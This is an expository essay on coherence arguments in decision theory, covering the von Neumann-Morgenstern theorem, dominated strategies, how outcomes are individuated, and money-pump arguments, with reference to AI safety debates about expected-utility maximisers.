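# Coherence without simplicity: what coherence arguments require of an agent's preferences and what they leave open

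## What it means for an agent to be coherent, and what it means for its goals to be simple

In decision theory, an agent (a person, firm or machine) is coherent if it couldn't get more of everything it wants by changing its decisions. Coherence depends on how an agent's choices fit together, not on what it wants, so a miser and a philanthropist can both be coherent.

Many writers argue that an agent that never needlessly gives up anything it wants must behave as if it assigned a number to each possible outcome and chose the option with the highest average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Decision theorists call this maximising expected utility. Sometimes these writers also infer that the numbers follow a short rule, meaning that the agent's goals are simple. Avoiding needless losses, behaving as if maximising expected utility and having a simple goal are three different properties,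 and each step from one to the next needs an argument.

### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls this a final outcome in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of expected utility theory. A lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A sure thing also counts as a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1.

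An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it likes X at least as much as Y. Strict preference and indifference are defined in terms of weak preference.

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: the agent has X ≽ Y and does not have Y ≽ X.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: the agent has both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.

Under these definitions, an agent can have neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X. Such an agent has a preferential gap between the two options, which differs from indifference.

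A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair and has X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). The options can then be ranked from worst to best, perhaps with ties, and any numbers that increase with rank and are equal for ties can serve as utilities.

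Numbers of this kind represent only the order of the agent's preferences, so they can't be used to judge risks. An even chance between options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while an even chance between options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. But if the option with utility 5 is the agent's favourite, giving it a utility of 10 would preserve the order and raise the second average to 5, above the first. Averaging utilities over a lottery requires numbers that also measure how much better one outcome is than another.

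### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed getting this measure from preferences among gambles, and in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned the idea into a theorem about lotteries with known probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms for deriving both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once he had the probabilities, he could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to get the utilities.

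Their theorem has four axioms. The versions below follow Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In them, pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: its comparisons chain together. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a strict preference leaves the preference standing. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z.
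- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the matter. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

Independence is stated with strict preference (≻), which rules out some agents that a version with ≽ would allow. Suppose an agent prefers a certain prize to any lesser chance of it, but is indifferent among all the lesser chances, from 99% down to zero. Mixing never reverses this agent's preferences, so it would satisfy the weaker version. Yet expected utility can't represent those preferences, because any utility function that ranks the prize above nothing also ranks half a chance of the prize above no chance.

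Now the theorem. Given a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences among all the lotteries over them satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

and pᵢ is the probability that L gives outcome oᵢ. An agent with such preferences is representable as an expected-utility maximiser. The phrase describes the pattern of its preferences, whatever goes on inside it. It need not multiply anything, or have a concept of utility.

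Constructing the utility function shows what each axiom contributes. Completeness and Transitivity let you rank the outcomes. Suppose, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, that you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that would make you indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Continuity, with the other axioms, guarantees that such a chance exists. Suppose it is 3/4. Independence then lets you replace Bangkok with that lottery wherever it appears. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, so you should prefer it to a lottery with a 1/3 chance of Cardiff and a 2/3 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance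 is its expected utility.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If you had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any constant b and any positive a, because every lottery's expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, which keeps the lotteries in the same order. No other change to u is allowed. The preferences fix the ratios between the gaps (here, Bangkok's lead over Amsterdam is three times Cardiff's lead over Bangkok) but not the scale or the zero point.

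An outcome's utility is therefore meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes. Comparing two agents' utilities requires a further assumption. You and I might have the same preferences over the three cities and every lottery among them, even though I love Cardiff and you merely dislike it less than the other two.

### Dominated strategies

The idea of loss comes from the concept of dominance, not from the theorem itself. A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If a shopper who cares only about bread and money passes a stall selling a loaf for two pounds and buys the same loaf for three at the next stall, she has followed a dominated strategy. Economists call her behaviour Pareto-suboptimal, and if a trader arranged it to pocket the difference, he has exploited her.

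A coherent agent's decisions can't be rearranged to get it more of everything it wants, where "more of everything" means more of at least one thing and less of none. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase this way in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a fruit trader has done worse across the board if different trades would have left her with the same plums and apples but one more orange and two more strawberries.

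When outcomes depend on chance, the online essay *Let's look for coherence theorems* defines one strategy as dominating another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and strictly better in at least one. This is a demanding standard for calling a strategy a mistake, because a strategy that does badly in almost every state is still undominated if each of its rivals does worse in at least one.

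### Simple utility functions

The natural measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits it takes to specify something in a fixed language, such as a particular programming language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A utility function is simple if it has a short description compared with a full list of its values. For example, "one unit of utility per dollar" covers a million possible bank balances in six words, while the list would have a million lines.

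Description length depends on the programming language, but a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language matters little for functions with long lists of values. A utility function's scale and zero point are also arbitrary, so adding a constant with a million random digits to every utility would make the description enormous without changing any preference. The relevant length is therefore that of the shortest description of any function that represents the same preferences.

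### Four agents

Coherence and simplicity are independent of each other, and four small agents are enough to show it.

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Takes the larger of any two sums of money | Ranks 100 dishes in a fixed, arbitrary order |
| Incoherent | Follows the rock-paper-scissors cycle | Decides each pair of dishes by one coin toss and keeps to the results |

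An agent that prefers more money to less is the easy case. Its utility function is the amount of money it has, and no sequence of free choices between sums will lead it to give up a larger sum for a smaller one.

The next agent's preferences come from a shuffled pile of 100 cards, each naming a different dish. The agent prefers whichever dish is higher in the pile, so we can assign the top dish a utility of 100, the next 99, and so on. Every swap it willingly makes moves it up the pile, so it never trades its way back to a dish it has given up, and its preferences among the dishes pass any consistency test. But its utility function almost certainly can't be described much more briefly than by listing the dishes in order. The instruction "prefer the higher card" is short only because it leaves out the order of the cards, which determines what the agent prefers.

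The rock-paper-scissors agent prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. These preferences have a short description, but no utility function fits them, because rock would need a lower number than paper, paper a lower number than scissors, and scissors a lower number than rock. If the agent will pay a little for each swap it prefers, a trader can charge it for three swaps that leave it with the object it started with.

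The last agent tosses a coin once for each pair of dishes and always sticks with the result. It gives the same answer whenever it is asked the same question, but its answers are almost surely incoherent. Any three dishes have eight equally likely patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. With 100 dishes there are 161,700 sets of three, so the expected number of cycles is about 40,000. The chance of finding no cycle in just 33 sets that share no dish is (3/4)³³, less than one in ten thousand, and the chance of finding none in all the sets is smaller still. Specifying this agent takes one bit for each of its 4,950 pairs, while a typical ranking of the same dishes takes about 525 bits. Coherence therefore shortens the description by ruling out most patterns of answers, but it still leaves hundreds of bits that no general rule supplies.

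### Theorems and money pumps

The term "coherence argument" covers two kinds of reasoning. One is the representation theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which proves that any preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. The proof does not show whether an agent should or will satisfy those axioms.

A money-pump argument is meant to give a reason for satisfying the axioms. In Gustafsson's version, an otherwise rational agent that violates some axiom ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every offer it would face. Gustafsson concludes that the violation is irrational. Unlike a purely mathematical theorem, the argument needs substantive premises about how the agent chooses, such as that its decision at each stage depends only on the options still open to it. Gustafsson thinks such arguments succeed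 for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but for Continuity he claims only something that is almost a money pump.

The usual vocabulary obscures this difference. Arbital's online entry *Coherence theorems* lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem alongside Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Only the Dutch book arguments concern loss, and they constrain degrees of belief. Thornley's title is a protest against conflating the two, since he could find no theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. He also notes that philosophers generally conclude from money pumps that rationality requires an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.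 The second conclusion is a prediction, so it needs evidence about how such agents come to be.

### From avoiding losses to expected utility

An argument about AI rests on this prediction. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out the argument, which he traces to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, that we should expect artificial systems with general cognitive abilities to behave as if maximising expected utility. Its premises are that such an agent avoids dominated strategies and that any agent violating one of the four axioms would sometimes pursue one. It follows that the agent satisfies the axioms, and so, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem is proven, so the doubt is all about the second premise, which money pumps are meant to support and which has to hold for each axiom.

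Some defenders would rather avoid the axioms. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* bases the case on other results, including Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, under which any undominated policy for acting on observations maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. This theorem does concern dominance, but as Thornley objects, it assumes complete and transitive preferences, and Arbital's version also assumes the utilities themselves. It can therefore explain why an agent that already has utilities should weigh them by probabilities, but not why the agent has utilities in the first place.

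A game in *Let's look for coherence theorems* shows that an undominated choice can fail to maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities the agent assigns. Someone has written down a whole number. You can decline to play or name a number, and if you name one, you lose if it is the hidden number and win otherwise. Winning is better than declining by b, and losing is worse than declining by a, where a and b are both positive. Declining is undominated, because any number you might have named could have been the hidden one. But naming a number that has probability p of being the hidden one has higher expected utility than declining whenever p is less than b/(a + b). Your probabilities must add up to 1 over infinitely many numbers, so some number has a probability below that threshold, and declining never maximises expected utility. This result depends on there being infinitely many numbers.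 With only ten, all equally likely, declining maximises expected utility if losing is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

### From expected utility to simple goals

A more obvious problem with inferring a simple utility function from expected utility is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem runs in both directions. If an agent assigns any numbers to the outcomes and chooses by expected utility, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. An agent that chooses this way using a random number for each of the 100 dish cards will satisfy the axioms for lotteries over dinners, but its utility function will take as long to describe as before.

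Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that if outcomes can be whole histories of what an agent does, every behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits is no evidence that the agent has goals. But if an agent works by maximising a utility function written out explicitly inside it, he argues, that function must be relatively simple, and he would then expect goal-driven behaviour most of the time. This may well be right, but it depends on the agent's internal machinery, which can differ between agents with the same preferences.

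## Deciding what counts as an outcome before testing anything

Tests of coherence check for clashes between choices, such as an agent choosing tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. To find a clash, you have to decide whether the tea in one choice is the same outcome as the tea in another. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't settle this, because it starts from a given set of outcomes, which can be drinks, bank balances or complete histories of the universe. Describing the outcomes too coarsely will make an agent with good reasons for its choices look incoherent, but any behaviour will look coherent if the description is fine enough.

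### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah supports his claim that every behaviour fits some utility function with a recipe from his 2018 essay. The following version scores whole histories.

1. Take the agent's policy, meaning the rule that fixes what it would do after any sequence of observations and actions.
2. Let each outcome be a complete history: everything the agent observes and does, from start to finish.
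3. Give utility 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions match its policy, and utility 0 to every other history.
4. Compare plans. If the agent follows its policy, it ends up in a history with utility 1 however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1 under any probabilities. No plan can beat that, because no history has a utility above 1.

Shah awards a point for each action that matches the policy. The policy may then fail to maximise the total if the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step, and to twitch at every later step if it is still on. Following the policy scores 1, but leaving the switch alone and then twitching for nine steps scores 9. Awarding nothing after the first departure from the policy fixes this, as does scoring whole histories.

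Suppose a robot can either twitch or rest at each of three steps, and it always twitches. There are eight possible sequences of actions, and the recipe gives utility 1 to twitch-twitch-twitch and 0 to the other seven. If the robot had rested at the second step, the recipe would have given the 1 to twitch-rest-twitch instead. An agent that acts at random fits too, since you can give every history the same utility and call the agent indifferent.

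We can therefore represent the robot as an expected-utility maximiser, and nobody can exploit it, because it wants nothing that a trader could take away. Shah doubts that such a robot has preferences in the ordinary sense.

The freedom to choose what the utilities are attached to turns up in ordinary life as well. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Say each flight costs £100 and she started with £1,000. If the outcomes are combinations of place and bank balance, she has swapped being at home with £1,000 for being at home with £800, and the airline has pumped her for £200. If the outcomes are ways of spending a weekend, she has bought a weekend in Paris. Most of us would accept the second description without a thought, but the theorem doesn't favour either. (Grace is restating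 Shah's argument here in order to oppose it: she thinks pressure towards coherence still makes goal-directed behaviour likelier.)

### Naming a resource

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, thinks Shah's recipe misses how coherence arguments are supposed to work. On his reading, you assume the agent wants more of some resource, such as money or energy, and infer its other preferences from how it spends that resource. If it spends some to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same situation by spending strictly less, however the world had turned out, it has wasted the resource and isn't maximising expected utility in the sense that matters.

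The twitching robot can fail a test of coherence once we specify a resource. Suppose the resource is battery charge and the outcomes are positions on the floor. The robot ends the day where it began, with a flat battery, but it could have rested and ended there with a full one. An agent needn't want the resource for its own sake. Money is useful for buying other things, and Wentworth expects the arguments to apply to living cells, which presumably have to use energy efficiently to survive.

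Shah accepts most of this. He agrees that coherence arguments constrain what an agent does if you assume that there is a resource, that the agent has no preferences about how the resource is used, and that it cares about other things it can get with the resource. He objects that people make these assumptions without stating them, then present the conclusion as if it followed from mathematics alone. Wentworth grants that the theorems don't show that suitable resources exist, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Anyone applying the theorems has to name the resource, which means making a claim about the agent that could be false.

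To tell whether an agent wasted a resource, we also need to know what else she values. The Paris traveller wants to keep her money, other things being equal. Whether she wasted £200 depends on whether the weekend in Paris also matters to her, and we can't learn that from her bank balance. Yudkowsky's essay allows this sort of preference. You are free to like some apples more than others, and the argument applies only once you have specified which things you prefer to which.

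### What the agent would have done

Wentworth also replies that if you know only one history, you can always say that whatever happened was what the agent most preferred. This gets harder if you also know what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, because one utility function then has to fit all of those choices.

Shah agrees that maximising expected utility is no longer an empty description once you have such knowledge, but he doesn't think this rescues the argument he was attacking. That argument starts only from the claim that a future AI system will be intelligent, or coherent, which isn't enough to work out what the system would do in unobserved circumstances. If you can examine a particular system, you could find this out and then reason about how coherent the system is.

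Shah arguably concedes too much here. His recipe already uses the agent's entire policy, including its responses to histories that never happen, so learning more of those responses can't contradict the result. Asking about extra circumstances can reveal incoherence only if the same outcome can occur in more than one of them. For example, if tea counts as the same outcome whatever the agent refused to get it, then a choice between tea and cocoa can conflict with the agent's other choices. But if tea after refusing coffee and tea after refusing cocoa are different outcomes, no two answers will conflict, however many questions you ask.

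### Snapshots and whole histories

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines attempts to apply coherence to behaviour over time. The theorem concerns preferences at a single moment, among alternatives of which only one can happen, but anyone testing a real agent watches a series of choices. Ngo tries to apply the theorem to such a series by defining outcomes in two ways, either as world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant, or as world-trajectories, which are ways for the entire universe to play out from beginning to end.

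His example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, and the agent could have stayed put, it seems to have paid $150 to be where it already was. If outcomes are trajectories, it prefers trajectories that include a round trip, and no series of choices could show that it is incoherent. Yudkowsky uses a circle like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have trajectories in mind.

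But a utility function over states, or snapshots of the world, can't express some sensible preferences. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot contains enough information to tell whether you succeeded, since the records of earlier readings might be missing or forged. Or you might want to play a great song all the way through. You wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that you had played the rest.

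Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking she has paid to reach a state she had never been in before. Her choices form a circle only if you group states by the features you consider important and ignore the rest, and no theorem specifies which features are important.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour, which seems too strong. (He has since added a note saying that he no longer trusts his two definitions, though he stands by the broad thrust.) His examples show that a snapshot of everything is useless as an outcome and that the theorems don't specify what to use instead. But they don't show that a test has no content once you have stated which snapshots count as the same outcome. Ngo says that if you refused an ice cream and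 then accepted the same offer a second later, he would take it as evidence that your preferences are incoherent, even though by then you would also remember refusing.

In a 2025 discussion, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, draws a distinction that is easier to use, between desires about the state of the world after the decision is over and desires about anything else. The second kind includes wanting to have kept a promise, or to have got something by honest means, even if the world ends up no different as a result. A utility function can accommodate both kinds, so in Byrnes's view utility functions imply nothing about behaviour until somebody puts constraints on them.

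Someone judging the trip round the Bay Area therefore has to ask which kind of desire the agent has, because the receipts don't show it. If the agent cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has left, it made a mistake, but if it cares about the journey, it may have got what it paid for.

### The same three choices under two descriptions

Philosophers were arguing about what counts as an outcome well before anyone applied the question to AI. Their standard example is Maurice, whom John Broome introduced in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out the case in detail. When offered two options at a time, Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, visiting Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home.

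With three outcomes, home (H), Rome (R) and mountaineering (M), his preferences are circular, like those of the rock-paper-scissors agent, so no utility function fits them.

Maurice objects to this description. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas turning down Rome is not cowardly. He therefore counts staying at home after passing up Rome (Hᵣ) and staying at home after passing up mountaineering (Hₘ) as different outcomes. With four outcomes, the utilities 3 for Hᵣ, 2 for R, 1 for M and 0 for Hₘ fit all his choices.

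| Offer | Maurice's choice | With three outcomes | With four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | H ≻ R | Hᵣ ≻ R (3 > 2) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | R ≻ M | R ≻ M (2 > 1) |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | M ≻ H | M ≻ Hₘ (1 > 0) |
| Pattern | | Circular | Consistent |

This rescue is suspiciously easy, because it would have worked however Maurice had answered. With three outcomes, two of the eight ways he could have answered are circular, just as with any three dishes. With four outcomes, all eight fit a ranking, because the comparisons form a chain from Hᵣ to R to M to Hₘ, and he is never asked to compare Hᵣ with Hₘ.

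Baccelli and Mongin (2021) argue in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that redescriptions typically save an axiom by making it not apply to the choices that seemed to violate it. They think that under a good redescription, the axiom and some of the agent's preferences would together require those choices.

Maurice's choices don't even show that home is the outcome to split. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. In her case, the outcome to split is Rome, into Rome with homesickness and Rome without it.

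Offering each of them home, Rome and mountaineering all at once could tell them apart. If Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, home drops to the bottom of his list and he should go to Rome. If Mauricette is homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home, Rome drops to the bottom of hers and she should go mountaineering. If Maurice stays at home instead, that counts against his explanation about cowardice. A redescription is worth using if it yields predictions like these about choices it wasn't designed to excuse.

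### Which redescriptions are legitimate

Broome accepts that some redescriptions are reasonable, but he worries that followers of David Hume can't limit them. Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who place no rational limits on preferences, from moderate Humeans, who hold that some patterns of preferences are irrational even though no single preference is. Broome argues that the moderate position can't be sustained. If any difference between two situations can make them different outcomes, the moderate Humean can't call any pattern of actual choices irrational.

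He suggests two ways out, both of which require judgements about what it is rational to want.

- Treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them justifies a preference.

If looking cowardly is not a good reason for a preference, then either Hᵣ and Hₘ are the same outcome or Maurice has to rank them equally. Either way, his preferences are circular again. Wolfgang Schwarz is sympathetic to something like the indifference approach. He would keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function.

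James Dreier thinks this asks too much of people. On the view he defends in *Rational preference* (1996), as Mamou reports it, Maurice may keep his preferences as long as he really cares about the relation between mountaineering and staying at home. His preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed that his choices went in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care. The test is whether he prefers Hᵣ (staying at home when the alternative was Rome) to M (going mountaineering). You can only ask him to imagine that choice, because if mountaineering were actually available, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering.

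Mamou finds this test unreliable. Mauricette fails it, since she would rather ski than stay at home whatever else was on offer, yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou also describes Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer Hᵣ to M, because avoiding homesickness in Rome is such a relief. Alanis passes the test, but because of a preference that doesn't explain her choices. Dreier could reply that we should ask about every imaginary comparison of this kind. That would resolve all three cases, but it would mean asking a great many strange questions.

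Baccelli and Mongin nevertheless prefer a rule in Dreier's spirit to Broome's. On this rule, two outcomes differ if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. (They also consider Philip Pettit's suggestion that outcomes differ when they have different properties that the agent wants or doesn't want, but they expect it to give the same answers.) They prefer this rule because an observer can nearly always think of some motive that would make a set of choices sensible, and it may not be the agent's motive. The rule's weakness is that you have to find out what the agent's preferences are. The agent may not draw the distinctions you have in mind, and in complicated cases may not understand the question.

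The rule based on actual preferences suits a test of coherence better, because coherence concerns whether an agent's decisions serve what it wants, and Broome's remedies would add a judgment about whether it ought to want it. Mamou reaches a related view on different grounds. He argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and so does not assess whether the description is a good one. If that is right, Broome has found a gap in the theory, and the moderate Humean can fill it with facts about what matters to the agent.

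Two examples from the economist Amartya Sen, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss, show what those facts might look like. In one, a guest offered two slices of cake takes the smaller, but when a still larger slice is added, she takes the middle one. She seems to have changed her mind about the first two slices because of a third that she didn't take. The natural explanation is that she never takes the largest slice, out of politeness. That explanation predicts that she will take the second-largest of four slices, so if she takes the smallest, she isn't just avoiding the largest.

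In Sen's other example, someone accepts an invitation to tea, but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about the host from the extra option. If that is why she declines, she should also decline when the host offers only tea but a neighbour has told her about the cocaine.

### Fixing the description in advance

These arguments suggest a procedure for anyone who has to test an agent's choices.

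1. Name the goods. Write down what you take the agent to want more of, including any resource that it would rather keep than spend. If you have left something out, the agent may look wasteful when it is buying the thing you forgot.
2. Say which differences between outcomes count. List the features that make two outcomes different for this agent, and the ones you will ignore, such as the time of day or a memory of having turned something down. If the agent cares how it gets somewhere, or about a feeling such as certainty, put that on the list. Your evidence should come from outside the choices under test: what the agent says, what it has paid for on other occasions, or, for a machine, what its makers built it to do.
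3. Fix both lists before you look at the choices. If you write them afterwards, you can clear or convict almost anyone.

Sometimes an agent will fail a test and then point to a difference you overlooked, as Maurice did. It may well be right. The difference should go on the list, but the agent should then be tested on new choices, because the old ones prompted the revision.

Suppose that, before seeing any receipts, you write down that Ngo's traveller wants money and cares which city she sleeps in, and you decide to ignore sunburn and memories. If she leaves San Francisco in the morning and is back by bedtime, she has lost $150 and gained nothing on your list, so she has followed a dominated strategy with respect to money and where she sleeps. If she had told you beforehand that she collects train journeys, your list would have included them too, and you would have to check whether she could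 have taken the same journeys for less money.

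## Testing for circular preferences with a money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of what it wants and nothing in return. An agent with circular preferences seems bound to accept such a series, so you can test for circular preferences by offering an agent the trades.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she cares only about her topping and her money, so a mushroom slice is the same outcome whatever she turned down to get it. She has a mushroom slice and one cent, and she thinks a better topping is worth more than a cent.

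| | Slice | Cents |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Mushroom | 1 |
| After paying a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 0 |
| After swapping pineapple for onion, free | Onion | 0 |
| After swapping onion for mushroom, free | Mushroom | 0 |

At every step she took the slice she preferred. If she had refused every offer, she would have the same slice and still have her cent, so she has followed a dominated strategy.

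### From Mr S. to the taxi

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr S., who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant because the prestige outweighs $500, but he prefers assistant to full because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. His department head takes a bribe to raise him from assistant to associate, then another $25 to make him a full professor. Because Mr S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, the department head can then take a further bribe to move him back. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" ten years later.

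Their main argument has Mr S. choose among all three jobs at once, with no bribes. Whichever job he picks, he prefers another, so his preferences can't guide his choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson doubts that they meant the story to show that Mr S. pays for something he could have kept for free. They may only have meant that he would regret any choice.

Davidson and colleagues also saw that Mr S. might change his mind between trades. Each choice could then come from a consistent ranking that he held only briefly. They suggested treating a preference as a lasting disposition and each choice as evidence of it, and said they would reconsider their verdict if they learned that he had changed his mind. Anyone running the test should therefore repeat the first question at the end. If the pizza customer would still pay a cent for pineapple, a change of mind is a less likely explanation.

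Steve Omohundro, one of the two writers to whom Bales traces the argument about AI, introduced circular preferences into writing on artificial agents with an example about travel. As Yudkowsky reports it, if you prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, you will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The example would work equally well with a loss of something other than time, as long as you care about it. Gustafsson points out that giving away money is not irrational if you don't prefer having more of it.

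### An agent that sees the offers coming

The pizza customer treated each offer as if it were the last. You can lose money to someone who knows more than you without being irrational, so the agents in Gustafsson's arguments know every offer in advance. A customer with that knowledge can use backward induction. She works out what she would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and continues back to the first.

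At the last offer, she would swap onion for mushroom. Accepting onion at the second offer would therefore leave her with mushroom, so she would refuse and keep the pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom. At the first offer, she thinks pineapple is worth a cent, so she makes that trade and no others. Hedden (2012) notes in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that she could also stop the pump by refusing the first trade, because the later offers depend on it.

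Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* overcomes this kind of foresight with an exploiter who repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, illustrates this with a trader, Mr Whippee, and a customer, Jones, who starts with a pint of vanilla. Refusing the first deal doesn't guarantee that Jones will keep her vanilla, because she might accept the same deal later. Reasoning backwards from the last offer, she accepts all three trades and pays.

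But this reasoning depends on what Jones would do after refusing a trade she should have accepted. If she had just made one irrational choice, she may have no reason to trust that her next one would be rational. If she expects to choose irrationally again, refusing the first trade can be the right choice.

### Paying before anything changes hands

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the dealing. Gustafsson's book calls it the Upfront Money Pump. In the pizza version, the customer has her mushroom slice and her cent, and the seller announces three offers:

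1. Pay a cent and keep your mushroom slice.
2. Swap your mushroom slice for an onion slice, free.
3. Swap your mushroom slice for a pineapple slice, free.

The decision tree is a single stem with a branch at each offer. If she accepts an offer, she leaves along its branch with what she chose. If she refuses, she moves up the stem to the next offer, and if she refuses all three, she reaches the top with her mushroom slice and her cent. She solves the tree from the top down.

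- At the third offer she would choose between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take the pineapple.
- At the second offer she would choose between onion now and pineapple later, and she would take the onion.
- At the first offer she chooses between mushroom without the cent and onion with it. She prefers mushroom to onion by more than a cent, so she pays.

She has paid a cent to keep the slice she already had. In effect, she is paying the seller to leave, because she knows she will end up with onion if he stays.

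The solution assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts her own rationality, at points she can reach by rational choices, not after a blunder. Suppose first that she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would take the pineapple there. Knowing this at the second offer, she would be irrational to refuse the onion, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. She would have to take the onion there. Knowing this at the first offer, she would be irrational to refuse to pay, which is again a contradiction. So she must pay at the first offer.

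A circle of n options needs n offers. The first is the chance to pay, and the rest are the other options in order of preference. If the customer's preferences among toppings don't depend on how much money she has, the seller can make three more offers before these and charge her two cents. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the sequence until the agent pays over a million dollars, although Gustafsson thinks a cent is enough to show that something is wrong.

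### What the pump assumes

Besides backward induction at points the agent can reach rationally, Gustafsson needs five assumptions.

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If you prefer one thing to another, you would still prefer it at some small enough price. This rules out a customer who has preferences but won't pay anything for them. If even the smallest coin is too much, the seller can ask for a small chance of getting it.
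- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what you can still reach from there, whatever you have already passed up.
- The series of offers is possible.
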